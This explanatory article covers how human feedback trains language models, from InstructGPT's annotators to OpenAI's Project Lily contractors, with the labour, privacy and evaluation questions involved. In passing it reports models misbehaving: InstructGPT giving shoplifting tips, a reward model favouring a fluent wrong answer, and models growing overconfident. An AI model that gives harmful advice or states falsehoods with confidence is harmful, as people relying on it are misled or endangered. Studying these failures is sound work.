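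Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could do this across many groups, but for legal reasons they could not select contractors by demographic group. They did not apply the cut-offs strictly, and their final choice was subjective. Two of the test's four parts rewarded agreement with the researchers, so it probably selected people who already judged answers much as OpenAI's staff did.

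OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT annotators changed during the project, as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure and fixed confusing or inconsistent instructions. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model when to refuse a request, which Ouyang and colleagues left to later work.

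Although truthfulness and harmlessness came first, annotators could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as legal or medical advice. The guidelines also required a truthful answer to reject a false premise in the question. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it was not enough to reply that the reasons were unclear. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

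On the screen, the annotator first read the prompt and one answer to it. They rated the answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, with 7 as the best, and ticked yes or no for a series of flags:

- whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, ignored a stated constraint or made up facts
- whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant, gave harmful advice, or encouraged violence or self-harm
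- whether it contained sexual or violent content, or denigrated a protected group
- whether it expressed an opinion or a moral judgement.

After rating each answer separately, the annotator ranked them all, with ties for answers of similar quality. The team trained the reward model on these rankings and used the 1-to-7 ratings and the flags to evaluate finished models.

An earlier version of the form asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how somebody might use the answer. Annotators can more easily decide whether a text contains violence, though that question is narrower.

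Annotators saw only the prompt, so they also had to guess what the user wanted. They marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous and could skip very unclear tasks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's reading may differ from what the user meant.

The team was small enough for the researchers to train the annotators and answer their questions in a shared chat room. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 annotators who replied agreed that the pay was fair, 18 found the work enjoyable, and six found it repetitive. These results are good, but fewer than half of the team replied, and people who enjoy a job may be more likely to fill in a survey about it.

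### Data bought by the batch

Many developers now buy their comparisons from a supplier. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the supplier first agree on detailed instructions. The early batches show where annotators have misunderstood the instructions, and the buyer expects to throw out more of this data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

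Timing matters because comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Models differ in how they write, so comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. If a team is not ready to train when the data arrives, its model may have changed by the time it uses the data. The team cannot easily postpone deliveries either, because suppliers schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, especially those who can judge mathematics or code. Demonstrations are less urgent because developers use them to train a base model directly, regardless of which model they trained before.

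Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model. He also reports that some suppliers failed to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Many newcomers avoid buying human feedback and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

The task has no standard form. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, annotators held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. The developers then reduced each rating to a simple preference for one reply. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of the creators of PPO, with asking whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers. People may favour answers that flatter them, and a separate judge might be less susceptible. But in a live conversation,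 the person writing the prompts has to choose a reply before continuing.

Published figures on scale are mostly old. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported about 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta collected for the project in 14 stages as the model improved, and only 27,540 demonstrations. InstructGPT's rankings had produced at most 1.2 million comparisons. The largest recent public datasets that Lambert names are from the chip maker Nvidia, and one of them, HelpSteer3-Preference, has only about 40,000 samples. He says the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, so we cannot tell whether the leading companies now use more or fewer human comparisons than Meta did in 2023.

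### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report on hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI pays to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. Their work broadly resembles that of the InstructGPT annotators but differs in several ways.

| | InstructGPT, 2022 | Project Lily, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 | Hundreds |
| Hired through | Upwork and Scale AI | Crossing Hurdles and Mercor |
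| Prompts | Customers' tests and annotators' own tasks | Real ChatGPT conversations |
| Context | The prompt alone | The conversation and a summary of the user's past use |
| Judgement | Score from 1 to 7, flags and a ranking | Score from 1 to 7 and a critique |
| Accuracy | A flag for made-up facts | Only obvious mistakes |
| Main evidence | OpenAI's own paper | Leaked documents and a contractor |

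According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises 404 Media's findings, contractors first write down what the user was trying to accomplish, then critique several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rate each from 1 to 7. If two replies to the same prompt get different scores, OpenAI can treat the pair as a comparison. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that the documents do not specify which model OpenAI is training.

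The criteria are largely about manner. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists flattery, patronising tones, too many emojis and "AI-speak" among the faults that contractors look for. Contractors also check whether the reply answers the question. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it must not claim human experiences, for example by beginning a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or telling users that it knows what something feels like.

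Project Lily's contractors do not check facts systematically. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably evaluates accuracy, and reports that safety checks, such as whether a user may be about to hurt someone, are separate from the project. This division may be sensible, since someone can judge tone well without knowing any medicine. But a confident, well-written falsehood could score highly in Project Lily, and OpenAI would then need other data to lower the score.

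Much of what is known about the job itself comes from one contractor in North America, who told 404 Media that the work pays more than $50 an hour and is "very rote", and that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict one another. This could damage the data. If the rule on emojis changes halfway through a project, two careful annotators can judge the same pair of replies in opposite ways, and a reward model trained on both judgements will treat the change of policy as random disagreement. InstructGPT's guidelines also changed, but its annotators could ask the researchers to explain them.

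OpenAI has confirmed less than the documents describe. It told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before contractors read a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website where it says people may review content to "improve model performance".

### Checking the annotators

A second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), followed on 22 September. It draws on further internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI projects. According to one document, such projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. That is too many for researchers to supervise through a chat room, so OpenAI's suppliers hire some contractors to review the work of others.

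Among other things, these reviewers check whether annotators have used AI, which the rules forbid. Reviewers themselves may not even use automatic translation or the writing aid Grammarly. They may not run AI-detection software either because, according to the guidelines, it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, frequent em dashes and work finished suspiciously fast. They must judge the overall pattern and must not tell annotators which signs they noticed, in case others learn to hide them.

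Two of the three contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one had seen "tons" of colleagues caught. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, confirmed that it bans AI on such projects and immediately removes anyone it catches. Neither Mercor nor the contractors gave a number, so the scale of the problem is unclear. It is also hard to know how many honest annotators reviewers wrongly accuse. If software cannot reliably recognise AI text, reviewers who rely on em dashes and speed may not do much better.

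A company that uses AI feedback itself still has reason to dismiss annotators who secretly supply it. When a developer collects AI feedback deliberately, it knows which judgements came from a model, can choose the model and can write its rules. An annotator who secretly pastes an answer into a chatbot takes away that knowledge and control, and the developer pays human rates for a model's judgement. If thousands of annotators use the same few chatbots, their mistakes will also tend to be similar, so averaging will not remove them. Project Lily is particularly exposed to this problem because its annotators judge whether replies sound too much like a chatbot, and a chatbot may not be the best judge of that.

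404 Media connects the practice with model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models get worse. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that the contractors' accounts are not evidence that this has happened at OpenAI. Research on collapse has mostly concerned models trained to imitate generated text. In a comparison, the annotator only chooses between two answers, both of which a model usually wrote anyway.

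A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies that the report does not name, described sabotaging the work by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating answers too.

This doubt seems partly justified under the Bradley–Terry formula. In the moon-landing example, honest annotators preferred the simple answer to the encyclopedia-style one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 points. If one annotator in ten chose at random, the share would fall to 84% and the gap to about 1.7. If one in ten reversed every choice, the share would be 80% and the gap about 1.4. The reward model would still score the simple answer higher until half of the annotators reversed every choice.

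This reassurance depends on many people judging similar answers. On a specialised subject, a developer may have only a few annotators, and one of them could do far more harm. The smaller gap also has a drawback, because it weakens the push towards the better answer relative to the KL penalty.

### From general workers to paid experts

The InstructGPT annotators judged answers to whatever customers asked. As models have improved, such broad judgements have become less useful for some tasks, such as checking advanced proofs, where few people can spot a mistake. Lambert says developers now use people mainly to provide preference data, write prompts and work on problems at the limit of what models can do.

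Some annotators correct a model's reasoning step by step instead of choosing between two answers. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by the writer circe, describes a friend, a student of mathematics and philosophy, who did this for Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier. He made up a problem with a single final answer, and a model tried to reason its way to it. He then marked the first wrong step and wrote a correct one, and the model continued from there. It usually took up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution, and other mathematicians had to approve each problem.

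The advertised pay was $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If both kinds took equally long, the average was $37.50. His actual pay was lower because he spent two hours on unpaid training and earned nothing for time spent on a problem if the model solved it too quickly. Outlier eventually closed his account for a violation it declined to specify.

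This is one person's experience, told by a friend who trains language models for a living and is openly critical of the industry. According to circe, bots answered the student's messages to Outlier, and the platform did not allow workers to talk to each other. InstructGPT's labellers, by contrast, had a shared chat room, and the OpenAI contractors whom Cox interviewed had Slack channels where they could ask for advice.

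The companies that supply this labour have become very valuable. Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to circe, and Mercor raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion. Meta paid about $14 billion in June 2025 for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which had also sold data to Meta's competitors.

A data breach at Mercor led to at least seven class-action lawsuits in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers, and that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Meta told the *Wall Street Journal* in April that it had paused its work with Mercor, and IBTimes Australia later described the relationship as over.

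Workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama, on a contract for OpenAI, were at the other end of the pay scale. In January 2023, an investigation by Billy Perrigo in *TIME* magazine reported that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading and labelling passages that described sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. Some said the work had left lasting psychological damage. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for toxic text, so the work differed from ranking ChatGPT's answers but served a related purpose. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

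In July 2023, former workers on the project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. In a related dispute, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that people who had moderated Facebook posts while employed by Sama could pursue their lawsuits against Meta in Kenya. The court did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

The contractor on Project Lily earns at least 25 times as much per hour as the Kenyan workers did. The comparison mixes different countries, years and tasks, so it does not show that pay has risen. More likely, the industry has been hiring from several labour markets at once. The Insider notes that $50 an hour is well above the usual rate for comparable content moderation work.

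### The people whose conversations are read

Real conversations are better material for annotation than invented prompts because they contain what users actually ask, but they also contain users' secrets. People confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist or a friend, and in several of the conversations that contractors reviewed, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential.

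Contractors on Project Lily do not see usernames. OpenAI first runs each conversation through a model called Privacy Filter, which is supposed to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations with little context. Contractors also see the "user memories summary", which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes roughly where they live. This context should help with a problem Ouyang and colleagues had, which was guessing a stranger's intentions from a single prompt, but it also makes it easier to work out who the user is.

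By default, OpenAI allows this use of conversations on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, but not those of business and education customers. Users can turn the setting off, but conversations from before the change remain eligible. Anthropic told 404 Media that its staff or contractors review conversations only from users who have turned on a setting called "Help improve our AI models", and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. IBTimes Australia presents this as a structural difference from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware is more sceptical of such settings, and writes that they are on by default in every chatbot its reporter could think of.

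Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people may review some saved conversations. Contractors at Meta saw real names and other private information in conversations with the company's chatbots, according to *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025). A spokesperson quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* said that Meta limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle it.

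Whether OpenAI has told its users enough is now a legal question. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had disclosed that people might read users' conversations. OpenAI did not answer, and named the help page only after the report appeared. Tom's Hardware found that the notice on this page was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but in a place where few users would see it. InstructGPT's customers, by contrast, had received an alert whenever they switched to the model.

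Under EU law, OpenAI may have to tell users that contractors will receive their conversations, even if the contractors cannot see usernames. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that an organisation collecting personal data must tell people at that point who will receive it, whether or not the recipient can identify them. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, concludes that OpenAI had this duty from the moment it collected each conversation. That seems a reasonable reading, but the case concerned an EU banking authority, and the court did not consider whether a help page is sufficient notice. Italy's data protection regulator had earlier fined OpenAI €15 million, of which €9 million was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said at the time it would appeal.

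Canadian regulators reached a similar view of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a May 2026 report summarised in Mondaq's *Canada’s OpenAI Findings*. The report examines both users' conversations and those written by human trainers. The regulators found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for some of its uses of personal information and had not informed people adequately. They accepted that developing ChatGPT could be a legitimate purpose but objected to how OpenAI had gone about it.

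Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in the United States two days after the first report on Project Lily. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and let "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

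## How much does human feedback improve a model's behaviour?

Researchers usually measure the effect of human feedback by showing people answers from models trained with and without it and asking which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT in 2022 and found a large improvement. The gains in truthfulness were smaller. Fine-tuned models also estimate their own chance of being right less accurately than base models do.

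### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each had the same architecture as GPT-3, so InstructGPT and GPT-3 models of the same size differed only in the fine-tuning. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts the team had not used in training.

When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

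The prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. GPT-3 users had instead learned to write text for the model to continue, such as a heading followed by "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." to get names for a baby boy. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

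Two of the researchers also each spent an hour looking for an opening prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the prompt that produced the answers the reward model scored highest. Annotators still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 with this prompt 71% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points.

The annotators' flags on each answer give some idea of what improved. InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task and to respect stated limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. In closed tasks, such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. Sexual and violent content hardly changed because, as OpenAI noted, both models rarely produced it.

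### Truth, toxicity and bias

The TruthfulQA results depend heavily on whether the answers are scored automatically or by people. Automatic scoring rated 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 69% of the largest InstructGPT's. But two of the test's creators pointed out that the automatic scores overstated the gain, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. When people rated the answers, the improvement was "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

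When told to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood with confidence.

To measure toxicity, the team gave the models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences, many of them already toxic, and used an automatic tool to score the continuations. The table gives the average scores for the models with 175 billion parameters. A higher score means more toxic text.

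| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and human ratings confirmed the improvement. Without that instruction, it did no better than GPT-3, and when asked to be offensive, it was considerably more toxic. The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions without making it much less toxic by default.

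InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, showed about as much bias as GPT-3 on two tests. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measure how strongly the model favours one version. The score is the entropy of that choice, which is 1 bit for a model with no preference. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and 0.410, and InstructGPT scored 0.737 and 0.413. An instruction to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's scores to 0.696 and 0.243, which counts as more bias. But the measure counts any strong preference as bias, even one that goes against the stereotype, so this drop is hard to interpret.

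### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

OpenAI's annotators had put helpfulness first when they judged the training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried to train for harmlessness as well. Crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better of two replies. In others they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

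Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on comparisons for one goal did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other, since a refusal is often the safest reply but the least useful. Training on both kinds of comparison produced an assistant that was still very helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful replies than one trained on helpfulness alone.

Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to write the assistant's side of some conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this result might not reflect performance on real tasks, and nobody in this test was trying to make the model fail.

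### Prompts, demonstrations and comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on both demonstrations and comparisons. To compare the effects of this training with that of a careful prompt, they measured how often each model beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the careful prompt did better, the model trained on demonstrations did better still, and the model also trained on comparisons did best.

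The direct comparisons with the finished InstructGPT give a rough idea of the size of each step. The last column shows the results as differences in reward, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula, where a 1-point advantage means winning 73% of the time.

| Opponent of the 175-billion InstructGPT | InstructGPT preferred | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with a careful prompt | 71% | 0.9 |
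| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations | 73% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% | 1.3 |

By this measure, the careful prompt closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Demonstrations did about as well as the prompt, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the two from these figures. The last stage, which used comparisons, made a large gain of about 1 point over demonstrations.

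These conversions are approximate. The model trained on FLAN beat the model trained on demonstrations 30% of the time. If the differences added up as the formula assumes, InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model about 87% of the time, but it won 78% of the time.

FLAN and T0 are public collections of academic language tasks, such as classification, written as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Annotators preferred the outputs of the model trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, most likely because customers mainly wanted open-ended writing. For these customers' requests, the kind of training task mattered more than the number of examples.

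The same reasoning may explain part of the advantage of comparisons. Only 11% of the prompts for InstructGPT's demonstrations came from customers, compared with 80% for its comparisons, and the test used customers' prompts. The demonstrations were also often very short. The comparisons might have added less if the demonstrations had been longer and had used customers' prompts.

The best-known argument for relying on demonstrations is *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any comparisons. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *LIMA* concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little fine-tuning to use it well.

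RLHF barely improved GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score of 73.7% for the base model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and 74.0% for the model after RLHF.

LIMA shows that a thousand good examples are enough to train a respectable assistant, though GPT-4 gave the better answer in 57% of cases. The two models started from different base models, so this result cannot isolate the effect of training on human comparisons of answers. InstructGPT is better evidence because its versions all started from GPT-3, and comparisons clearly improved them.

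The contribution of each training method is harder to isolate in newer commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning and RLHF alongside "new supervision techniques", so a test of the finished model cannot show how much of its behaviour comes from RLHF.

### The alignment tax

Training a model to please customers can make it worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large loss would encourage developers to use capable but misaligned models. The next table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored on four public tests with no worked examples in the prompt.

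| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered all four scores, and the SQuADv2 score fell by about a third. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above its original level. Adding this text did not noticeably change how much annotators liked the answers.

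The mixture did little to restore performance on DROP, which had fallen mostly during the earlier supervised fine-tuning. But when the prompt contained a few worked examples, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and InstructGPT with the mixture scored 33.3. This suggests that the model could still do most of the reasoning but no longer gave answers in the expected form without examples. DROP compares the words of an answer with those of a short target answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence can lose points.

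Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of the mixture, raising it to as much as 100 times the usual value on the smallest model. The lost scores never fully returned, and the reward fell considerably. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining text covers everything else the model had learned. Mixing in pretraining text roughly doubled the training time. Even with the mixture, when the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP slipped slightly below GPT-3's.

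Bai and colleagues did not mix in any pretraining text, and found that the effect on ability depended on model size. Their small models lost a lot of ability. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on most tests when given no worked examples, and did about as well as before when given some. They warned that research on small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusion.

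This is hard to reconcile with the losses of the much larger InstructGPT. The tests differed, and Anthropic's main comparison did not include translation, SQuADv2 or DROP. But both teams used HellaSwag, and ordinary RLHF lowered OpenAI's score on it and raised Anthropic's. The training recipe must matter as well as the size, but we cannot tell from these two studies which part of the recipe matters.

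The exam scores for GPT-4 before and after RLHF also suggest a low tax, at least on multiple-choice questions.

### Confidence after training

A model's confidence can become less reliable while its average exam score stays the same, as happened with GPT-4. More recent models have the same problem.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six openly available models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their base versions. They used MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects, and took the probability that a model gave to each option as its confidence. They then sorted these probabilities into ten bands and measured the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Averaged over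 the six models, their results were as follows:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Fine-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Fine-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

The fine-tuned models were slightly more accurate but much worse at estimating whether their answers were correct. In the chat format, the error in these estimates rose from 6 to 11 points for the largest Llama model and from 6 to 42 points for the smallest Gemma model.

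Preference training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, as the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty shows. Suppose that on some kind of question a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and that the first answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, training multiplies that answer's odds by e², or about 7.4. The model's confidence in the first answer rises to about 95%, but that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

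Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models can make this worse by scoring confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are correct. However, the six models had been through all of their developers' fine-tuning, which may have included much more than preference training. The results show that something after pretraining harms calibration, but they don't measure how much of the harm comes from human comparisons.

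Asking the model how sure it is has had mixed success in avoiding the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated was substantially better calibrated than the probabilities they gave their answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked for a percentage. The average calibration error was 61 points in the chat format, compared with 39 for the base models. Because only one option in four is right, a model that claimed to be certain of every option would have an error of 75 points, so some of these models were close to agreeing with whatever they were shown.

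The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference ranged from 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure of confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without any retraining, though it does not fully restore the calibration of the base model.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that models are poorly calibrated because developers train them to do well on the measures they report, which seldom include calibration. If that is right, calibration could improve fairly quickly once developers had a reason to care about it.

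### Were the judges too close to the training?

Most of the evidence that RLHF helps comes from annotators' opinions, whereas calibration can be checked against an answer key. In the main InstructGPT tests, the annotators who judged the model had also supplied the training data. If they shared an unusual preference, such as a fondness for numbered lists, the model would learn it and the annotators would then rate its answers more highly for it.

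To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, which had favoured people who agreed with the researchers. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The reward models also did nearly as well on new annotators, predicting their choices with accuracy only about 3 points below the 72.4% they reached on annotators they had learned from.

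The result is also more convincing because the team used the reward model to select the careful prompt for GPT-3, the version of the model trained on demonstrations, and the versions trained on FLAN and T0. If the reward model had picked up the annotators' odd tastes, its choices would have helped these baselines as well as InstructGPT.

These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT was preferred only because it suited a few dozen individuals, but they do not establish that its users would have made the same choices. The second group of annotators came from the same two suppliers as the first and was also doing paid work for OpenAI. Neither group had written the customers' prompts or had to use the answers. Two groups of annotators can also agree and both miss an error that an expert would notice at once.

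Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. Perhaps training on many people's choices averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

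### What improves most, and what improves least

Human feedback most improves the aspects of a model's behaviour that annotators can judge within seconds, such as attempting the task, keeping to the requested length and using a suitable tone. GPT-3 could often do these things when given a better prompt, so the training only had to make them the default.

Human feedback can also greatly change how often a model refuses, but only if developers train for refusals. When Ouyang and colleagues asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with similar questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT answered with practical tips, such as switching bar codes and bribing an employee. On this prompt, human feedback turned a useless reply into a harmful one because the annotators had put helpfulness first. Anthropic's training on harmful conversations made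 its models much less likely to give such answers.

Truthfulness improves less, partly because it takes longer to check. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying was not helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In one test, the reward model compared two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. It strongly preferred a long, fluent reply that got the number of electors wrong to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search.

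Asking annotators to reward caution does not fully solve this. InstructGPT's annotators were told to favour answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to hedge even when the answer was obvious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories, though it added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them.

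## Do annotators' choices express real preferences?

RLHF treats each comparison as evidence of what a person prefers. If annotators often choose carelessly, or pick an answer because it is longer, the reward model learns from those choices too. The simplest check is whether two people shown the same answers choose the same one.

### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT annotators who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A second group, hired only to test the models, agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

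Suppose every comparison is equally hard and each annotator independently sides with the majority view with probability p. Two annotators agree if both side with the majority or both go against it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726,

which gives p ≈ 0.84. Agreement of 72.6% sounds poor, but under these assumptions each annotator takes the majority view about 84% of the time. For the second group the figure is 87%. Errors at this rate would do little harm if several people judged each pair, because a vote among five annotators would match the majority view of the whole pool about 97% of the time.

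Some comparisons are harder than others. One pair may contain a good answer and gibberish, while another contains two answers that differ by a few words. In an extreme case, annotators might all agree on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 55%. Two annotators would then agree about 72.6% of the time, but more votes would not settle the pairs on which they chose at random. Annotators' errors are also not independent. If most annotators favour the longer answer, they will agree more often without being more correct.

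This uncertainty makes it hard to judge how good a reward model is. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new annotators with 69.6%. A reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is judging, so the best it can do is predict the majority's choice. If all pairs were equally hard, that would give 84% accuracy, and these reward models would have a lot of room to improve. If annotators chose at random on 55% of the pairs and all agreed on the rest, the limit would be 72.6%, and the reward models would already be close to it. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs puts the limit in between. To find the limit, a developer would need many people to judge the same pairs, which is expensive.

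### Ratings with no preference behind them

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that before developers deal with disagreement between annotators, they should ask whether each annotator had any preference to report. They draw on survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

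On this account, a rating may express a real preference, which should stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. It may instead express a preference the annotator formed on the spot from whatever stood out. For example, many people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean comforting. Some ratings express no preference at all.

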